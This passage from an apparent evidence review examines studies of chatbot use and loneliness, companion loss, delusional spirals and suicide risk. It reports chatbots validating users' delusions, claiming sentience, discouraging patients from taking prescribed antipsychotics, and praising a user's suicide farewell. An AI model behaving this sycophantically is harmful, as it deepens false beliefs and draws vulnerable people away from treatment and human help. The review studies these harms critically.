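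The warm chatbots did not improve psychological health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into a score for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and social ties). The emotional health scores of the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error 0.05), so even a small benefit of warmth is unlikely. Their social health scores differed by 0.04, which could be chance. Warm chatbots lifted people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

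All these participants talked to a chatbot, so comparing the warm and cold versions can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared them with 1,506 people in a separate study, who had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. After a month of daily conversations, people who discussed policy had better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who discussed their feelings had about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations are more a missed opportunity than a source of harm.

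However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month or the single session. Those who sign up for daily conversations may be more sociable, or have steadier lives, than those who sign up for one. The same problem affects a test in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. About 44% did so after a month, with odds twice as high as after a single session. In the single-session study, where researchers assigned the chatbot's warmth at random, a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later. This supports the idea that attachment takes repeated contact.

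### Trials of companionship and loneliness

A conversation with a chatbot can temporarily ease loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as another person did and better than YouTube videos. Over a week, the relief recurred after each use. The conversations lasted 15 minutes, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, and an empathetic chatbot worked better than one that was merely helpful. Trials lasting several weeks instead measure whether people are less lonely in general.

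In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI and the rest at MIT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays.

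The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how far to go beyond the five minutes, so this result is observational, and someone who had a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more because of it. The researchers did assign conversation topics. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic did, but also less dependent on the chatbot, so loneliness can rise while dependence falls.

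People who were lonely at the start of this trial were mostly still lonely at the end, which reflects how stable loneliness is more than any effect of ChatGPT. In exploratory analyses, people who attach easily to others tended to end up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how they rated the activity's effect on their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

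Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether vulnerable people reacted more strongly. They compared 31 Replika users who had more mental health problems, more loneliness and lower self-esteem with the other 47. The vulnerable group reported no greater effect on their social lives. Users who wanted company most at the start were more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported larger and mostly positive effects on their relationships. But their scores on the broader scale of social health did not change accordingly, so they may have felt a benefit that did not extend to the rest of their lives.

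Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users said they had kept using the chatbot. For most people assigned to it, then, Replika was less habit-forming than word games. Six of the 65 Replika users who answered were still using it, but a trial of this size can't show whether any of them was becoming dependent.

In a third trial, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Fellow students had an advantage over the chatbot because they could turn up in the same lecture and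 become friends. The comparison is still the right one for a student who could text either, but it doesn't apply to the housebound woman unless someone finds her a person to text.

In the largest trial, personal conversations with chatbots made people lonelier. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group reported more loneliness and depressive feeling and less satisfaction with life, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group spent less time with friends and family, though they found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov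 that such conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding.

The trial had enough participants to detect very small changes, so the rise in loneliness may be small. The control group also had no daily task, and spending half an hour a day writing about the same grievances in a diary might have done some of the same harm. But participants also spent less time with other people, as one would expect if chatbot use was replacing that time.

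In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered at that point. The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not for those who used it for more minutes a day.

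Only 3.2% of these users' collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, and most people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that during the block they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A chatbot can therefore reduce human contact even among people who aren't attached to it, because they can ask it questions they would otherwise have called someone about. Participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel better. Still, the results of adding chatbot conversations in France and removing chatbots in America both suggest that chatbot use slightly increases loneliness on average.

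### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can show who turns to chatbots by choice. Most trials can't, because researchers assign the participants' activity. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. According to PsyPost, 2,149 people completed at least one of the four surveys. Dunn also worked on the trial with first-semester students.

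Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not detectably reduce their connection. Folk and Dunn conclude that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

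The broader measure is also more stable, which may explain part of the difference. If someone's score hardly changes in a year, there is little change for chatbot use to predict, while answers to a question about feeling isolated can change after a bad month. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the researchers tracked major events such as breakups and house moves, which removes some obvious confounding. But a slow falling-out with a friend, or the first weeks of a depression, could still increase both chatbot use and isolation.

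Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship at the second survey, whatever their original purpose. People whose use stayed intensive had lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between sustained intensive use and lower wellbeing.

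This fits the idea that chatbots crowd out human contact, but the evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing. Unhappy people may go out less and chat more as a result, which would produce the same pattern. The study modelled wellbeing as an effect of chatbot use and did not test whether low wellbeing led to more use. The link was also tiny. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity of use at the start had wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by way of continued use. The second survey lacked 63% of the original participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them.

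Zhang and colleagues do not establish whether lonely users fare worse. An earlier survey by the same Stanford laboratory suggests they might. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), wellbeing was lower among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. Having few ties and needing support would lower anyone's wellbeing with or without a chatbot, so this finding doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed.

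Suh and colleagues found no sign that lonely people are more prone to problematic use. They surveyed 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which some had used AI daily for social and emotional purposes. Age was the only personal characteristic that reliably predicted problems regulating AI use; loneliness, mental health status and earlier AI use did not. People's motives for using AI also predicted these problems, mainly through whether they used it to manage their feelings and much less through how often they used it. This supports distinguishing dependence from heavy use, but the result is partly circular because the questionnaire on problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety among the symptoms.

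In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues studied 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika". They compared these users' posts from the year before and the year after joining a Replika forum with posts by similar users who did not use companion chatbots. The Replika users came to write more about other people and express more grief, but also more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers separately interviewed 18 people who used AI companions, some of whom said the chatbot gave them a place to rehearse difficult conversations.

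Matching people on their past posts can't account for a crisis that began the week they downloaded the app. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that interviewees often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. Anyone who starts using Replika after a bereavement would write more about grief the following year even without the app.

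### Why the results differ

Many of the disagreements between studies arise because they compared the chatbot with different things. People did better with an AI companion than with YouTube, about as well as with a one-sentence journal, and worse than with another student. Compared with carrying on as usual, using an AI companion seems to leave people slightly worse off. These findings can all be true, and which one matters for a particular user depends on what that person would otherwise be doing.

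Whether a chatbot appears to reduce loneliness can also depend on when researchers measure it. Someone may feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot each night and still be lonelier at the end of the month if those conversations replaced a weekly phone call. A questionnaire given straight after a conversation would record only the short-term relief.

The smaller trials did not have enough participants to detect the effects reported in the larger ones. A simple two-group trial needs roughly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about what Zhao and colleagues found. Guingrich and Graziano had fewer than 80 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.45. Their result rules out a large average effect of Replika over three weeks, but not a small one in either direction. The comparison of 31 vulnerable users with 47 others is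 even less sensitive.

A few people can also be seriously harmed even when a trial finds no average effect or a small average benefit. If one user in 50 became lonelier by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect that, more than in all these trials combined.

Finally, most trials assign companionship to people who weren't looking for it. That removes confounding, but it may also exclude the people who would become dependent. In a 28-day ChatGPT trial reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said beforehand whether they would choose AI or a human to talk to about personal matters. AI support was better only for those who chose AI, but it also shifted the preferences of those who hadn't. If these results hold, trials that assign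 use understate the comfort that willing users get, and even unwilling users may return to it.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies regularly retire or retrain chatbots, and outages cut users off without warning. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on Soulmate, a companion app whose users described its closure as losing a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Admirers of GPT-4o begged OpenAI not to shut the model down, even though the rest of ChatGPT was still available to them.

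Ordinary users seem to cope much better. When Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for two weeks, they detected no effect on people's emotional state. However, they recruited only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, which would tend to exclude anyone who couldn't bear to. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, between 2.0% and 3.5% of people felt worse after saying a final goodbye to their chatbot at most settings, but 15.8% did with the coldest chatbot, perhaps because its curt reply to a friendly farewell hurt more than losing it.

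Grief over a lost chatbot companion shows attachment but not necessarily dependence, since people also grieve for dogs and for friends who were good for them. What happens afterwards is more informative. If someone starts ringing friends again, the chatbot had probably been replacing contact with them. If a housebound woman loses her chatbot and nobody takes its place, she has lost her only daily conversation.

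Suddenly making an overly warm chatbot colder is risky because users who are already attached to it experience the change as a rejection, even though the colder version may be better for people who have not yet formed an attachment. To learn how much distress such changes cause and whether it passes, companies could retire a model on different dates for randomly chosen groups of users and ask all of them how they are sleeping and whom they have seen that week. They could also test whether several weeks' notice helps.

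## Delusional beliefs

Unlike an ordinary mistake, a delusion persists when the evidence goes against it. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that he has found a new law of physics, and a physicist shows him the error. He was only mistaken if he then drops the idea, but he may be deluded if he concludes that the physicist is part of a plot to suppress his discovery. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Clinicians decide whether such an idea amounts to illness by looking at how convinced the person is and how much the idea preoccupies and distresses them.

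Delusions are often part of psychosis, which can also involve hallucinations or disordered thinking. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and elated or irritable mood, in which people sleep little, talk fast and take risks. They can also have delusions, typically grandiose ones such as believing they have a unique mission. Mania is the hallmark of bipolar disorder, but drugs can also trigger it. Manic episodes usually end, so a patient who recovers after giving up a chatbot might have recovered anyway.

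"AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis. Most reported cases involve delusions, and far fewer involve hallucinations or disordered thought, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026). People use the label for four different claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Someone who is ill has delusions about AI | A clinician's description of the delusions |
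| A chatbot strengthens a delusion that someone already has | Signs that the person gets worse after the chatbot's replies, and by more than they would have without them |
| A chatbot brings on an episode in someone predisposed to one | More episodes, or earlier ones, among predisposed people who use chatbots than among similar people who don't |
| A chatbot causes illness in someone who would have stayed well | Additional people falling ill, and not just the same people falling ill sooner |

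A single case can rarely show which of the last two claims is true, because a predisposition may be invisible until the first episode. A woman who becomes manic at 25 with no psychiatric history might have become manic at 27 even if she had never used a chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises a typology that puts both claims under one heading, the chatbot as "catalyst".

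### The proposed feedback loop

Augustin and his co-authors trace the idea that chatbots might worsen delusions to Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark. In 2023 he suggested that people prone to psychosis might be at risk because the conversations feel real and few people understand the technology, which leaves room for suspicion. Later accounts put more weight on sycophancy. In 2026 a team led by Hamilton Morrin of King's College London published a fuller account in The Lancet Psychiatry, based on 20 cases from news reports. They describe a pattern in which a person starts with ordinary use, gradually drifts away from reality, and eventually acts on the new beliefs.

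An invented student can illustrate the steps that these accounts have in common:

1. He has a tentative belief. He has been under strain, and he wonders whether the songs in his playlist are meant for him.
2. The chatbot agrees that the pattern is striking, where a friend might have asked if he was all right.
3. It elaborates. When he asks what the songs could mean, it produces a meaning that fits what he has told it about his life.
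4. The conversation becomes more absorbing than anything else he is doing, so he spends more time on it.
5. He sleeps less and sees fewer people, which makes him more prone to odd ideas and leaves nobody to question them.
6. He comes back more certain and states the belief as fact, which invites firmer agreement.

In the third step, the chatbot goes beyond ordinary sycophancy by adding details to a suspicion the user already has. Augustin and his co-authors cite news reports about a man who asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It reportedly claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

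A loop like this need not run out of control. Suppose each rise in conviction leads, one round later, to a further rise g times as large. If g is below 1, the rises shrink, and together they come to

total rise = first rise / (1 − g)

With g at 0.3, the loop turns a first rise of 1 point in conviction into 1.4 points, a negligible difference. With g at 0.8 the total is 5 points, and at 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or more, the formula no longer applies and conviction keeps growing. Nobody has measured g, but the arithmetic suggests how most people could discuss strange ideas with an agreeable chatbot without harm, while a few bad nights could make someone who is already close to delusion delusional.

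Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability comes first and leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. Early mania makes people talkative and sleepless, and a chatbot may be all they have to talk to at four in the morning. A record of longer chats, less sleep and firmer beliefs would therefore look much the same even if the chatbot's replies had no effect.

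### Delusions about AI

People with psychosis had delusions about machines long before chatbots existed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) cites a 1919 description of an "influencing machine", a schizophrenic delusion that included invisible wires running to the patient's bed. Later patients had delusions about radio, television, satellites and the internet. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* suggests that each technology lends itself to particular beliefs. Algorithms choose what people see online so precisely that it feels like surveillance. Chatbots' fluent answers invite the belief that the machine has intentions.

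In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) use this history to argue that AI psychosis is a familiar illness in a new form. They are right that nobody has shown it to be a new disease. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is sending him signals might have believed the same of a radio in 1950, so the subject of a delusion is weak evidence of its cause.

Unlike a radio, a chatbot can tell a user that his delusion is correct. Carlbring and Andersson accept that this ability to reply may change the risk, since a chatbot can collude with a delusion in a way a book can't. Such collusion has a precedent in *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusions. Augustin and his co-authors treat the comparison as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no delusion of its own to pass on. A closer comparison might be a companion who goes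 along with anything and never gets tired. Such people exist, but most patients don't have one available at all times.

### Strengthening an existing delusion

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, paliperidone, but six weeks later he had improved little. By then he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which had repeatedly backed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

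Noah's doctors switched him to monthly injections so that he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a tablet. Without arguing about whether he was right, they agreed with him to delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and limit its use to brief supervised tasks. Over about three months his conviction weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

The patient's delusion began before chatbot use took up his evenings. His case also suggests that a chatbot could cause harm by encouraging people to stop their medication, since those who skip antipsychotics tend to stay ill. However, many patients stop without any encouragement. The team changed his drug and his chatbot use at the same time, so his recovery doesn't show which change helped.

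The drug-related case that Shah and Morrin report is better documented, because the patient gave them a transcript. He had taken about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania usually brings a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care, implying that he wasn't ill because he had asked.

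The chatbot also gave some sensible advice, telling him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed in the emergency department. He refused the drug, citing a chatbot's advice, and the doctors then detained him under mental health law.

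Shah and Morrin think the drugs more likely caused the episode and say they can't determine whether the chatbot contributed. Its clearest effect was on his treatment, though that effect may have been brief. On the ward he accepted olanzapine, under a care plan that ruled out using ChatGPT. He later stopped taking olanzapine during a second hospital stay and still recovered. Looking back, he wrote that psychosis had made him vulnerable and that technology had amplified the vulnerability. He had also put the same prompt to a different language model and instead got a suggestion to speak to a doctor.

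#### The Danish records

Østergaard and two colleagues looked for such cases in the notes of nearly 54,000 patients whom the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region treated between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested at their request. Of more than ten million notes, 181 contained one of these terms, and those notes concerned 126 patients.

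Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as to learn about their symptoms or to find company when lonely, and 20 who got help with practical tasks.

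Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this doesn't measure how common harm was, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or "the AI". Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg in Aarhus University's *New research*. He may be right, but the notes could also make chatbots look more harmful than they are, since a psychiatrist is more likely to write down that a chatbot confirmed a patient's fears than that it helped with an everyday task. The 11 also include patients whose delusions were merely about a chatbot, not fed by one. Mentions of apparently harmful use rose over the period, which Østergaard attributes partly to growing awareness among staff.

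### Two-way influence in chat logs

Chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people, with more than 390,000 messages in total. JCOTS cites the same collection. Many of the 19 came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. The researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion, so the collection can't show how common such signs are in chatbot conversations overall.

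Researchers used Google's Gemini to label each message for 28 features and checked samples by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o where the model was known, presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their replies. They described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance in 37.5%.

The finding that over 70% of replies were sycophantic depends on a broad definition of sycophancy. The definition includes any reply that summarises the user's words to signal understanding, as 36.3% of all replies did. Counsellors do this too, and it is much easier to defend than telling someone that his theory will change history.

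Moore and colleagues also found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long as after other messages. This fits the step in the loop where elaboration leads to more use. The same pattern would appear if people who were already absorbed both stayed longer and fell in love more often.

Mehta and colleagues used the same collection to ask whether the influence runs both ways. In their labelling, the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of messages and the users in 15.3%, perhaps partly because longer messages have more room for an endorsement. Their statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely and then fades:

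push remaining after n turns = initial strength × (1/2)^(n / half-life)

The model adds up all the remaining pushes to predict the next message. Their strength is measured in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Whose messages influence whose | Initial strength | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's on the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
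| Chatbot's on the user's | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's on the user's own | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's on the chatbot's own | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A statistical model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the chat logs much better than one without it. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but after about two turns this effect was weaker than the chatbot's effect on the user. The chatbot's own earlier replies had by far the largest cumulative influence, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional reply on average.

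This makes sense because each reply from a language model continues a conversation that includes its earlier replies. Once the chatbot has affirmed a secret mission, the mission is part of the text it continues. This is also a reason to delete the history and turn off memory, as the young man's doctors did with Noah. Some users undo such a reset themselves. One person in Moore and colleagues' collection asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one new conversation after another.

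Mehta and colleagues caution that they found a statistical dependence between messages over time, which does not prove cause. If a conversation is all about the user's supposed secret mission, both sides will keep endorsing it, and the chatbot's last reply will help predict the user's next message even if he would have written it anyway. The labelling software may have added to the effect. It read the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have influenced how it labelled an ambiguous answer. When the researchers checked the labels, about a third of the user messages flagged as delusional were not delusional according to most human raters.

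Despite these weaknesses, chatbots probably do sometimes strengthen existing delusions. In the transcripts, chatbots plainly confirm false beliefs, and two patients turned down treatment after a chatbot encouraged them to. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has compared these patients with similar ones who got different replies. Arguing with a delusion often fails too, so a blunter chatbot might not have helped.

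Mehta and colleagues rule out an experiment that provokes delusions because it would be unethical. But researchers could randomly assign half of a group of patients who already use a chatbot to a version that acknowledges their distress without endorsing their delusional beliefs. They could then track how firmly patients in each half hold those beliefs and whether the patients take their medication.

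### Bringing on an episode

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and strange behaviour. She was speaking rapidly, had grandiose delusions, believed that other people could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, going back three months.

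The chatbot had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said that she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it and that it was "like a replacement friend".

The chats came before her symptoms and resemble them in content, including the ancestors. But Aquilina lists many other possible contributors. The girl had a family history of mood disorder and had been anxious and depressed before, with suicidal thoughts. She was lonely, had been bullied, and was under pressure at school. She probably had a virus and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment. She became depressed about two months after the first visit, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

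Given that diagnosis, she might well have had a first episode without the chatbot. The chatbot may have brought the episode forward, which would still be a serious harm to a girl of 13. It is also unclear whether the chatbot's replies or the late nights did the damage. Lack of sleep can trigger mania in people prone to it, so a chatbot that disagreed with her but kept her up until three in the morning might have been nearly as harmful. If so, a company would protect such users more by getting them to stop chatting at midnight than by correcting what the chatbot tells them about past lives.

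Sleep loss also features in the most cited American case, which Olisaeloka and colleagues summarise. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother, and a chatbot assured her she was not crazy. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reports that her symptoms began after about two sleepless nights of intensive chatbot use. She also had depression and anxiety and was taking a stimulant. After treatment in hospital she stopped her antipsychotic, went on using the chatbot, and fell ill again.

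When a side effect goes away after a patient stops a drug and returns when they restart it, doctors take this as good evidence that the drug caused it. The woman's relapse is weaker evidence that the chatbot was responsible, because she had also stopped the medication treating her psychosis, which could explain the relapse by itself.

There are fewer such cases than the reviews suggest. Abesadze and colleagues report 35 clinical cases, but these are 35 publications, including opinion pieces, other reviews and a survey of students. The reports on the American woman and the young man with Noah are among the 35.

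Chance alone would also produce some convincing cases. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that psychotic illness tends to emerge at the age when AI use is heaviest. Suppose a million young people talk to chatbots every day, and 300 of them would have a first psychotic episode this year even without chatbots. Many would tell the chatbot about their new beliefs, and it would agree with some of them. Their parents would find logs much like the girl's, even though the chatbot had not caused any of the episodes.

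Chatbots could plausibly bring on episodes in predisposed people, particularly through lost sleep, but this is unproven. To test it, researchers could recruit young people with a family history of psychosis or bipolar disorder and record their chatbot use and sleep before any of them falls ill. They could then see whether heavy users have more episodes than lighter users who were equally sleepless and distressed at the start.

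### Illness in people who would have stayed well

The largest set of cases comes from a form on the Human Line Project's website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through it between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote 90. Two raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third settled disagreements.

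The raters found delusions clearly present in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 persecutory beliefs and 47 a belief that the AI was conscious. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102. Across all 185 reports, the raters found only three in which a chatbot had challenged someone's beliefs, but the form for relatives had no question about this.

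Only 5.9% of the reports mention an earlier psychotic disorder, but the true share may be higher because the form for relatives didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people reporting their own experience, 8.4% had a psychotic disorder and 54.7% had some psychiatric diagnosis. Many of them therefore had some existing vulnerability, although a diagnosis such as anxiety is very different from psychosis.

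The raters coded 44.9% of the reports as the first presentation of a new mental illness, but they often disagreed about this (kappa 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more about whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52). Nobody checked the reports against medical records, and everyone who filled in the form already thought that a chatbot had done harm. The same support group supplied many of the chat logs that Moore and Mehta analysed, so the three studies are not independent and may include some of the same people.

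Some patients seem to have been well beforehand, including the software developer whom Treuer and Incze describe. But Augustin and his co-authors conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. There is no good evidence on whether chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

Of the 185 reports, 86 include a date for when the harm began, mostly between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations in April 2025, but that growing use of chatbots alone may explain the cluster.

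The update lasted only days, so it can't explain six months of cases. But the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the memory feature remained. The cluster also ended soon after the less validating GPT-5 arrived in August. If growing use had caused the cluster, there should have been even more cases in the autumn and winter.

But the way the reports were collected could have produced the same pattern. The form opened in August 2025, when people were most likely to report something recent. It took reports only until early February, and respondents typically described symptoms that had lasted about four months, so many people who fell ill in November would not yet have written in.

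Comparing chatbots would be more informative. If growing use explains the cluster, new cases per million users should have stayed level for every chatbot. If GPT-4o's behaviour explains it, the rate should have jumped among ChatGPT users in the spring of 2025 and fallen after August, with no such change among Claude or Gemini users. The 185 reports don't allow a reliable comparison, because 126 involve ChatGPT and only 15 involve the other two. With users' consent, researchers could link OpenAI's records of which users had which model and when to health services' records of admissions for a first episode of psychosis.

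## Suicide and self-harm

Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without intending to die. The public evidence about chatbots is almost entirely about suicide and suicide attempts, so it shows little about whether chatbots make other self-harm more common.

A chatbot could contribute to a suicide in at least five ways. A chat log can show most of them, but it rarely contains enough to judge whether they affected the outcome.

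| What the chatbot does | What a chat log could show | What else one would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages suicide | Replies that approve of dying or praise a plan | Whether the person was still undecided |
| Gives harmful information | The information | Whether the person used it, and would have found it elsewhere |
| Discourages the person from telling others | Advice to keep the distress secret | Whether the person was close to telling someone |
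| Fails to respond to a clear warning | A plain statement of intent, followed by an ordinary reply | Whether a better response would have brought help in time |
| Takes the place of help | Months of confiding in the chatbot | Whether the person would otherwise have confided in a human |

Sycophancy best explains why chatbots encourage suicide when they do. People who are suicidal often believe that they are a burden, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may agree with that too. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, quotes a farewell message in which a chatbot praised the user.

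Chatbot companies can also fail to respond to warnings. A tiny group at OpenAI had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

A chatbot can take the place of help from other people even if none of its replies is bad. Someone might never call a friend because they talk every night to a chatbot that is kind, refuses every dangerous request and recommends a crisis line. Training a chatbot to avoid dangerous replies would not remove this risk.

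### Contribution, cause and legal responsibility

Suicide rarely has a single cause. A chatbot can contribute to the death of someone who is also depressed, sleeping badly and newly out of work, without being the sole or main cause. In the usual scientific sense, the chatbot contributed if the person would have lived had it behaved differently and everything else stayed the same. By the same test, the person's depression could also have contributed.

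This is easier to estimate for a group than for one person. Let r₀ be a group's risk of death with a careful chatbot and r₁ its risk with a careless one. Of the deaths that occur with the careless chatbot, the share that the careful one would have avoided is

avoidable share = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 people in a severe crisis would die within a year if they used a careful chatbot, and 150 would die if they used a careless one. The careless chatbot causes 50 extra deaths, a third of the total, but nobody can tell which 50, and each of the 150 deaths would probably have happened anyway. Civil courts normally ask what is more likely than not, so a court with only these figures would reject all 150 claims. If 250 people died with the careless chatbot, the share it caused would be 60%, and the court could uphold every claim, including those of the 100 families whose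 relative would have died anyway.

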